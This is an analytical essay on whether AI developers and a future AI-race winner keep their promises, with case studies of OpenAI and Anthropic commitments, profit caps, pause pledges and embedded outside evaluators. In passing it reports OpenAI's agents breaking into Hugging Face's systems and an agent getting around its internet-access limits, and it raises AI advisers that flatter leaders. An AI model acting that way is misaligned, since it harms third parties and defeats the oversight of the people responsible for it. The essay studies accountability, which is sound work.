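Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read that last phrase as the end of the clause. Little of it remained by then. The October 2025 agreement had already removed the clause's central term by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models even after AGI.

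Both companies had reasons to want the final change, and neither broke the agreement. OpenAI had agreed to a deal in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft talked of disputing it but took no legal action. Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can sell its models through other cloud providers. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, but only up to a cap. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI can no longer end its payments early by declaring AGI. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* quotes a statement in which the companies gave their reasons as "flexibility, certainty and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly".

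The public, which was supposed to benefit from the mission the clause protected, had no vote. How much it lost is hard to judge. The clause would have taken rights from Microsoft and left them with OpenAI, and the public would have gained only if OpenAI had used those rights for the public's benefit. Profits of $100 billion are also a poor test of whether a technology is dangerous or transformative. And the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early to escape its obligations, and Microsoft a reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Two sensible companies might have wanted to remove it even if they cared a great deal about the public.

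OpenAI and Microsoft still needed each other, which is probably why both got something from the revision. The case is therefore better evidence about the missing signature than about a winner's power to dictate terms. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the April revision was at least the third since the start of 2025. If the parties can change a promise about AGI that often before AGI arrives, while they are still roughly matched, a promise meant to last for centuries afterwards offers only weak assurance.

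### The case for letting parties change their promises

Pledges should still be possible to change, because nobody writing one today knows what transformative AI will do, who will be affected or what the pledge's words will mean by then. The companies that agreed to the AGI clause, for example, spent years failing to settle what AGI was. A pledge to keep all AI systems under human control might turn out to protect people, or it might prevent something that everyone, including future generations, would want.

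Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013) describes a paper by Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Oliver Hart, which proposes that parties deliberately leave gaps in contracts because explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder. A clause written for one situation gives each side a fixed idea of what it deserves, so the two sides may quarrel in a situation the clause doesn't fit.

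The chance to revise an agreement may also persuade parties to sign it. Forethought gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. For AI, the drawback is that a review held after one side has pulled ahead will produce terms that reflect its new power. If both sides know the date of the review, they may also race to be stronger when it comes, and the original agreement may collapse before then.

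Forethought distinguishes a deal that was a mistake when the parties made it from one that a party merely regrets. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of certain mistakes. Forethought suggests that impartial bodies could go further with deals about post-AGI resources, and void them if a party seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known. A winner that no longer wants to share merely regrets the deal, like a homeowner who paid for insurance and had no fire.

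An impartial body could apply this standard only if the winner accepted its rulings, so it helps most while the parties are still evenly matched. Before anyone has won, the parties can fix a badly written pledge, and neither side can dictate the changes. A pledge could also require that changes after a certain point have the consent of a body representing people who didn't sign. If the winner could appoint that body's members or cut off its funding, it could get the body's consent about as easily as the loser's.

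## When a winner breaks its word, is it bad faith or a change of mind?

A winner that cannot buy a release from its promise, or doesn't bother to, may break it. It may be reneging strategically, with its values unchanged, or its values may have drifted. The people who lose out may not care which it was, but a safeguard against bad faith may do nothing to stop a winner whose values have changed.

Both can happen in the two-power example. Suppose the winner's leaders have little use for great wealth and value the 5,000 units they promised to hand over at only 1,000. They would lose 2,000 by breaking the promise, 1,500 through courts and trading partners and 500 through their own guilt, so they keep it. If the courts and partners can no longer penalize them, they would lose only 500, so they break the promise, although they care about the same things as before. Suppose instead that the courts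 and partners can still penalize them, but the leaders take up a grand project and come to value the 5,000 units at 4,000. They then break the promise because what they care about has changed.

### Disagreeing with one's later self

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes a person whose preferences shift, unlike the government in Kydland and Prescott's work two decades later, whose aims never change. The person spreads his consumption over his life and gives less weight to pleasures that are further away. Because the weight depends on how far off a pleasure is, it changes as the date approaches.

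Suppose a company's leaders can either seize 10 units next year or keep a promise to wait and receive 12 the year after. They give full weight to the present, a weight of 0.5 to next year and 0.45 to the year after. Today they prefer to wait, because waiting is worth 5.4 and seizing is worth 5. When next year arrives, seizing is worth 10 and waiting only 6, so they break the promise. Strotz proved that people avoid such reversals only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Leaders who cut the weight by a tenth for each year of delay would prefer to wait on both dates.

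Strotz's person can see the change coming, since his circumstances turn out as he expected and he learns nothing new. He can therefore commit himself in advance, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. (Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.) If he can't commit himself, he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. For a contender in the AI race, that would mean promising the 500 units it will hand over instead of 5,000.

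Economists still mostly study changes of mind that a discount rate can describe. Shefrin (2025) gives repeated procrastination as a typical example of what they mean by a changing utility function. But a winner's leaders could also lose their ideals altogether, which a discount rate can't describe.

### The nobleman and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse her consent if he ever asks for it. "I regard my ideals as essential to me", he tells her (quoted in Beck, 1989, *Parfit and the Russians*), and he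 wants her to treat a husband who has lost them as a different man.

In middle age he inherits, changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document. She refuses, because she made her promise to the young man, and the older man can't release her from it. Parfit approves, since he thinks that people may reasonably speak of "an earlier self" after a great change of character or ideals, and that promises are made to selves.

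This arrangement avoids the weakness of the treaties in which the loser sells its claim for almost nothing. The wife has instructions to refuse a release, even if everybody present would welcome it. But she would probably be richer if her husband kept the estate, so the plan depends entirely on her character.

Beck raises two objections. First, if the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away his inheritance, since nobody can bind someone else with a promise. Second, if twenty years can make the husband a different person, they can do the same to his wife, who would then no longer owe the young man anything. Beck adds that the husband keeps many of his memories and much of his character, so he may keep some right to release her from her promise.

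The objection about signing away another self's inheritance matters less for companies and states than for people. A treaty still binds a state after its government changes, and a company must honour contracts that its former managers signed, so a winner can't escape a pledge by pointing out that different people made it. Beck's point about the wife matters more, because whoever holds a winner to its promise will also change over the centuries.

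### What might change a winner?

The simplest way for a winner to drift from its promise is for its leaders to be replaced, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose a winner changes leaders every ten years, and each leader who cares about the promise has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another who does. If a single indifferent leader is enough to break the promise for good, its chance of surviving 300 years is about 4 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance at each handover, it is about 74 per cent. New leaders may be less likely to care about the promise than people picked at random, if those who want power for themselves are the keenest to get the job.

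Even if the same leaders stay in power, their advisers can change their minds. A winner's leaders will probably get much of their advice from AI systems. If developers train those systems partly on whether users like the answers, the systems may learn to agree with the people they advise, and leaders who are tired of a promise will hear persuasive arguments for dropping it. Someone who controlled the systems could also steer the leaders deliberately. Leaders may also learn something true about morality, which is the hardest case for anyone who wants to bind them to their promises.

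Power itself may change people. Many experiments on this only ask people to imagine having power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave it to business students in Switzerland, with real money at stake. They randomly chose 162 students as leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Every leader could gain 50 points by making the followers lose 60 in total, and some could gain 150 by making them lose 180. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the design with 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders took extra points at their followers' expense, with the probabilities Bendahan and colleagues estimated in the first column of results and the shares Giurge and colleagues observed in the second.

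| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Adding a fourth option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but adding followers did so only in the first. Neither result shows that the leaders' values changed. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, so it was more tempting. And when three followers shared the loss that came with the 50 points, each lost 20 instead of 60, which may have made the choice easier to excuse.

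Giurge and colleagues also measured the leaders' moral reasoning, after the leaders learned how much power they had and before they divided the money. The leaders ranked the considerations that mattered most in three moral dilemmas. Leaders with three followers put less weight on principles such as justice, but did not clearly take more money. Leaders with the extra option took more money, but their moral reasoning was not significantly different. In this experiment, then, the selfish choices came mainly from the larger temptation, as strategic reneging would predict. The result disappears if the analysis includes 14 leaders whom the researchers had left out because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

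In a second experiment, which is closer to a pledge, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish split, and the researchers told the participants this. Then 168 of them acted as leaders for fifteen rounds. After five rounds, some leaders gained two more followers, and after ten they gained the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish split beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those whose power had grown. Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

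Even so, more than half of the leaders with little power also broke the norm they had endorsed. They had said what a responsible leader should do, which is easier than promising to do it. A few rounds played by students for small sums also can't show how years of real power would affect someone. But the experiment suggests that sincere statements made before someone has power are poor predictors of how they will use it.

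There is less evidence that power changes how people think. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that power makes people worse at taking others' perspectives. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) failed to replicate this in *Many Labs 3*, according to *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tested three more samples and estimated an odds ratio of 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

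Part of the trouble may be that the usual ways of making people feel powerful can fail, as they did in the first two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*. Bendahan and colleagues also cite a finding that high-status people behave less ethically, but two field replications in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* found no such link. Power may affect different people in different ways. Lamprinakos describes a 2024 study in which power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on which of a person's thoughts it validated.

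### How could anyone tell?

A winner that breaks its promise in bad faith will usually claim to have changed its mind, because people forgive a sincere change of mind more readily than greed. Its leaders may even believe the claim. Courts may no longer be able to punish bad faith, but the engineers and soldiers who have to carry out the leaders' orders could still refuse if they recognize it.

The timing of a change of mind is some evidence of whether it is sincere. A winner that first objects to a promise just after others lose the power to enforce it deserves suspicion, though this isn't proof of bad faith, because gaining power could also have changed its values. A contender that announces a change of mind while others can still punish it is more believable, because it risks punishment by being open. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development while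 its customers and competitors could still respond.

Outsiders can also tell a change of mind from bad faith more easily if the promiser states in advance what would change its mind. Suppose a power promises to share its resources unless the other side starts a war. If it later refuses to share because the other side started one, outsiders can check that reason, but they can't check a refusal based on a theory of justice that nobody had mentioned before. A person who really reconsiders a moral question will sometimes conclude that he owes more than he thought, so a winner whose every new insight lets it keep more has probably not reconsidered seriously.

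Compensation may be the best evidence of why a winner broke its word. Suppose the winner in the two-power example says it can't hand over the 5,000 units because the loser's government would use them to oppress its people. It could instead put all 5,000 into a fund for those people that neither government controls. A winner that does this has not broken its word for the money. If it offers the loser 2 units and keeps the rest, it has only paid a token amount to get out of its promise. Refusing to pay is less informative, because a leader who has genuinely become greedy since making the promise would also refuse.

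### A penalty or a keeper?

A strategic breaker weighs costs and benefits by the values it had when it made the promise, so others can work out beforehand how large a penalty will deter it. In the example at the start of this section, any penalty that kept the leaders' total cost above 1,000 would have been enough. After they conceived their grand project, it would have taken a cost of 4,000 to deter them, and leaders who believed the project would save millions of lives might accept any penalty.

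Penalties can still work against the kind of change Strotz described, because the person knows roughly how impatient he will become. They work badly when nobody can predict what a future leader will want. In that case, someone other than the winner has to hold the promise, as the nobleman's wife did, and have the power to refuse to release the winner from it. This gives little protection if the winner can bribe or dismiss that person. Outsiders can't predict which way a promise will fail, so they probably need both safeguards, though a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could get rid of either.

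### When the later self knows better

The nobleman's story seems to favour binding because most readers like the young man's ideals. Suppose he had instead defended serfdom and made his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. In middle age he sees that serfdom is wrong, but she refuses to release him. The same document and loyalty would now keep people in bondage. Parfit notes that most of us would welcome some changes in our characters as improvements.

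Strotz could find no neutral way to decide which of a person's successive selves should have authority. He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. It isn't obvious why the first brother's wishes should bind the last. The comparison fits a company or a state even better, because its successive leaders are different people. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often.

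Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the binding starts a couple of years later, since a person is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide resources between two distant dates. He worried about deals that bring an immediate benefit and leave the burden to a later self. AI pledges are partly like this, because the promiser gains trust, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation now, while its successors bear the burden.

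Unlike Strotz's saver, who owes nothing to anyone except himself, a company that makes a pledge in the AI race also has obligations to others, such as a rival that slowed down because it believed the promise. A winner that learns its promise was a mistake may be right to break it, but it still owes something to those who relied on it.

How strictly to bind a winner depends on how often its changes of mind would be improvements. If one in five would be, leaving the winner free to act on them makes sense only if a good change brings more than four times as much benefit as a bad one does harm. This condition is harder to meet when the winner has promised shared deliberation, because a winner with better values can argue for them there. If it would eventually persuade people, breaking the promise only saves the time persuasion would have taken.

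A winner that has changed its mind might be right and still fail to persuade others, just as an opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society could have lost every vote. Such a winner would do harm by keeping its promise. But a winner that had merely grown used to power could be just as sure that it was right. Breaking a promise to wait may also be impossible to undo, whereas a winner that keeps waiting can still act later. This argument for binding the winner to its promise is weaker when the promise is to hand over wealth or territory, because the winner may not be able to take back what it has given.

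## What became of the promises AI developers have already made?

Nobody has won the AI race, so no company has yet faced a winner's temptation to break its word. But the contenders have made many promises, and the time to keep several of them has already come. Most concern present conduct, such as how a company tests its models, so they aren't pledges in the strict sense. They still show what companies do when a promise becomes burdensome and competitors, courts and customers can respond.

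### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the White House. These included searching their models for dangers, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the promises, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

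Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

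The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The companies most likely to win the race had the best scores, though some of the others hardly build the kind of model the promises covered.

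Companies scored worst on protecting weights, where eleven of the 16 got zero. (The paper puts the average for this promise at 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. The difference is exactly what results from giving Palantir zero, as the text does, or 100 per cent, as the full table does.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company might guard its weights well and sensibly say little about how. Some scores are probably too generous. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

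The researchers also couldn't observe whether the promises changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but companies that want to sell a model would do that anyway. The 53 per cent therefore measures how much evidence companies chose to publish, which is a poor guide to how often they keep promises that put them at a disadvantage.

### The cap on investors' profits

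OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company to raise money and limited what that company's investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI's tax filing for that year described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The cap on investors' profits was close to a pledge, since it would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company whose investors could own shares with uncapped profits. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, ending the cap after six years. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept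 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft received 27 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in May 2025 that OpenAI's profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did when there were many strong AGI companies.

If the capped claims of all investors came to 100 units, the nonprofit gave up the right it had under the cap to everything above 100, and instead receives 26 per cent of the total under the new arrangement.

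| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 13 |
| 120 | 20 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 2,600 |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if the company is worth less than about 135 units, and much worse if it wins the race. (The foundation also has a warrant that would give it more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up part of the difference.)

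Altman's reason doesn't explain why investors insisted on removing the cap. If competition were going to keep returns below the cap, the cap would cost them nothing. They may have had more ordinary motives, since later investors had lower caps and an unusual structure makes shares harder to sell.

Other people's interests had some protection in this case because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the plan and obtained concessions before letting it proceed. For example, the foundation still appoints the company's directors.

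OpenAI also rewrote its mission. Gioino focuses on the removal of the word "safely", but OpenAI also dropped a promise to distribute AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The mission is now only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal", but a company that kept most of the benefits for itself could more easily claim to have met the new wording than the old.

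### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute [processing power] we've secured to date".

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised share of computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI's plan for making advanced AI safe, which depended on building an automated safety researcher, may now be obsolete.

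Unlike with the profit cap, OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced or explained any change to this promise. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later, the team's 20 units would by then have been 2 per cent of the total. So the company apparently fell short on a promise that became easier to keep as it grew. But computing power was scarce in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI couldn't use what it gave to safety research for its next model.

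### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safety measures that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow those measures.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and the world might be no safer.

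This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. By the time it changed the policy, it had more to lose by stopping. Anthropic doesn't appear to have paused under the promise in the nearly two and a half years it lasted, so it may have given the promise up before keeping it had ever required much sacrifice. On the other hand, it announced the change instead of waiting until a pause was due and then ignoring the policy.

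Under version 3, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, so much depends on whether it judges its own position accurately. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, examined part of the August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

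Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic, which had let METR see the evidence, said it would publish its own account of where it stood. The disagreement shows how much a company can loosen a promise, without rewriting it, by deciding that the conditions for acting haven't been met.

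### Letting outsiders in

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that the usual outside tests couldn't have caught the problem, because evaluators generally tested a finished model shortly before its release and the problem arose much earlier in development.

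On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to this regardless of what other developers did, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The promises didn't require either company to pause or give up money, but keeping them would let outsiders see things the companies might prefer to hide.

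Anthropic began about a month later. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for the main team at Anthropic with those for Apollo Research at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
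|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
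| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, but the company's other evaluators have less freedom. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The same report says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

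A separate METR investigation shows how much a company can hide through redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to find that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

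Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would make the dangers worse. He may well be right, but a company could use the same reason to withhold almost any evidence about how it builds its models. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

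OpenAI's programme is further from its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may discourage staff from reporting problems their managers would rather keep quiet.

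Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged giving METR a narrower task than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

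Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, and didn't mention Altman's promise. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can point to the weaker one when asked whether it kept its word. Altman set no date and OpenAI could still widen the access, so at the end of November the promise was partly kept and not clearly broken.

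Even full access would provide only part of what people usually mean by accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition with three conditions: others can observe what a party does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Evaluators help with observation, and their reports may embarrass a company into explaining itself, but they can't fine it or stop a training run.

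### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a model it planned to release in October. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

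OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to have safeguards in place before developing models with the most dangerous capabilities, so its pauses are evidence that such a promise can influence a company's behavior. But Anthropic also paused, six months after dropping its promise to do so. Both companies had self-interested reasons to stop, since an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulation, and may also do damage inside the company.

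The pauses were still costly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI said it would delay its own sale beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. But the pauses lasted weeks rather than years, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume.

### Do companies revise their promises or break them?

In these cases, companies revised their promises more often than they openly broke them. OpenAI removed the profit cap with its investors' agreement, and had earlier rewritten the AGI clause with Microsoft's agreement. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a weaker one and published the new text. Only the promise of computing power appears to have gone unmet without any announcement.

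This count probably understates the number of broken promises. Companies usually publish a document when they revise a promise, but outsiders may never hear about a quiet breach unless employees talk, as they did about the Superalignment team. Some of Wang and colleagues' zeros may also be quiet breaches. On the other hand, journalists are more likely to write about broken promises than kept ones. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but nobody has compiled a complete record for the industry.

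The distinction between revising and breaking a promise matters less when the promiser can revise it alone. OpenAI needed its investors' consent to change their terms. Anthropic didn't need consent from the people its pause was supposed to protect, so it could release itself from the promise by publishing a new version of its policy. In the case of OpenAI's profit cap, the attorneys general could act for the public, and the public got something in return.

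It is harder to tell whether promises weaken because the stakes rise. OpenAI removed the cap when it needed billions of dollars, and the promise to pause was dropped when competition was intense. But the stakes rose throughout the period, so a change at almost any date would have followed an increase. Some promises also became stronger. In September 2026, with more money at stake than ever, Amodei and Altman offered outsiders more access than either company had given before. The Hugging Face attack and public alarm had made it harder to refuse. Promises seem to weaken under pressure from investors and competitors and to strengthen under pressure from accidents and officials, but a handful of cases can't establish this.

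None of these companies had a decisive strategic advantage, and having one would probably affect some promises differently from others. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors might overtake it. A company far ahead of its competitors would have less to fear from pausing, so winners may be more willing to slow down than this record suggests. An advantage could push either way on promises to share money. OpenAI removed its profit cap because it needed investors. A winner wouldn't need them, but it would have far more to keep for itself, and it might not have to ask an attorney general for permission.

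## How do vague promises let their makers escape?

A company that wants to get out of a clear promise has to break or rewrite it, and outsiders can check its actions against the text. If the promise is vague, the company can do mostly what it wants and still say that it kept its word.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what each party must do in every situation that could arise. All long contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, so it matters a great deal who decides what the contract leaves open. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this power the residual right of control, and argued that owning something means having that right over it. If a lease doesn't mention solar panels, for example, the landlord decides whether the tenant can put them on the roof.

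An AI developer owns its models and controls its computing power, so it decides whatever its pledges leave open. With an ordinary contract, a court can overrule the owner's interpretation based on what the parties must reasonably have meant. No court could overrule a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, so the winner would decide what its own promise meant.

### What vagueness is worth to a winner

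A winner keeps its promise only if the breach cost is at least as large as what it would gain by breaking it. But other people impose most of that cost, and they do so only if they conclude that the winner broke its word. Let $p$ be the chance that they reach that conclusion. Ignoring the winner's own guilt, it keeps the promise only if

$$p\,C \ge u(W)-u(W-s).$$

Suppose the winner in the two-power example would lose 6,000 units if everyone agreed that it had broken its promise. If the promise was to hand over 5,000 units, anyone can count them, so $p$ is 1 and the winner pays. Suppose instead that it promised "a fair share", which the loser took to mean half. The winner hands over 3,000 and calls that fair, which saves it 2,000. If there is a one-in-four chance that the others treat this as a breach, the expected cost is only 1,500, so underpaying is worthwhile. The chance would have to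 be at least one in three to deter it. (Vague wording probably reduces guilt too, since leaders can more easily persuade themselves that 3,000 is fair.)

Even readers with nothing to gain from a generous reading disagree about whether someone has kept a vague promise. The two researchers who checked AI companies' 2023 White House promises disagreed on about a quarter of their answers.

### Where the exits are

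A single word can give a promiser a way out. The table lists six common gaps, with an example of each and what the promiser can say when somebody complains.

| Gap | What the promiser can say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An undefined trigger | "That hasn't happened yet." | The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft |
| A condition that the promiser judges | "We checked, and we aren't there." | Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" |
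| No named beneficiary | "We didn't owe it to you in particular." | OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity" |
| No date | "We're still working on it." | Altman's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access |
| "Should" in place of "will" | "We said it would be a good idea." | The White House Accord of September 2026 |
| A right to amend alone | "That was the old version." | Anthropic's promise to pause |

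The promiser's right to judge is probably the most useful of these to a winner, because it can turn almost any other word into a loophole. Even a promise with a date, a beneficiary and the word "will" gives little protection if the winner decides what its terms mean.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes an unusually bold promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI said it feared a race in the last stage of development that would leave no time for safety precautions. It wrote "we commit" but left almost everything else about the promise open.

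The Charter names nobody to judge whether a project is value-aligned, so OpenAI is the judge. It would be assessing a competitor when a favourable answer would oblige it to give up the race. The Charter also doesn't specify whose values count. A project could have stricter safety rules than OpenAI's, and OpenAI could still object to its owners, its government or its plans for the profits. The people judging could raise these objections honestly, since it's easy to see faults in a rival.

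Anthropic would be the obvious test. Its founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $800 billion valuation had put it on a par with OpenAI by April 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether Anthropic would qualify.

The Charter's seemingly precise example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" this. To estimate a rival's chance of success, OpenAI would also need to know things that the rival keeps secret, and nobody could easily prove the estimate wrong. If OpenAI put the chance at 45 per cent and the rival succeeded a year later, the estimate might still have been reasonable.

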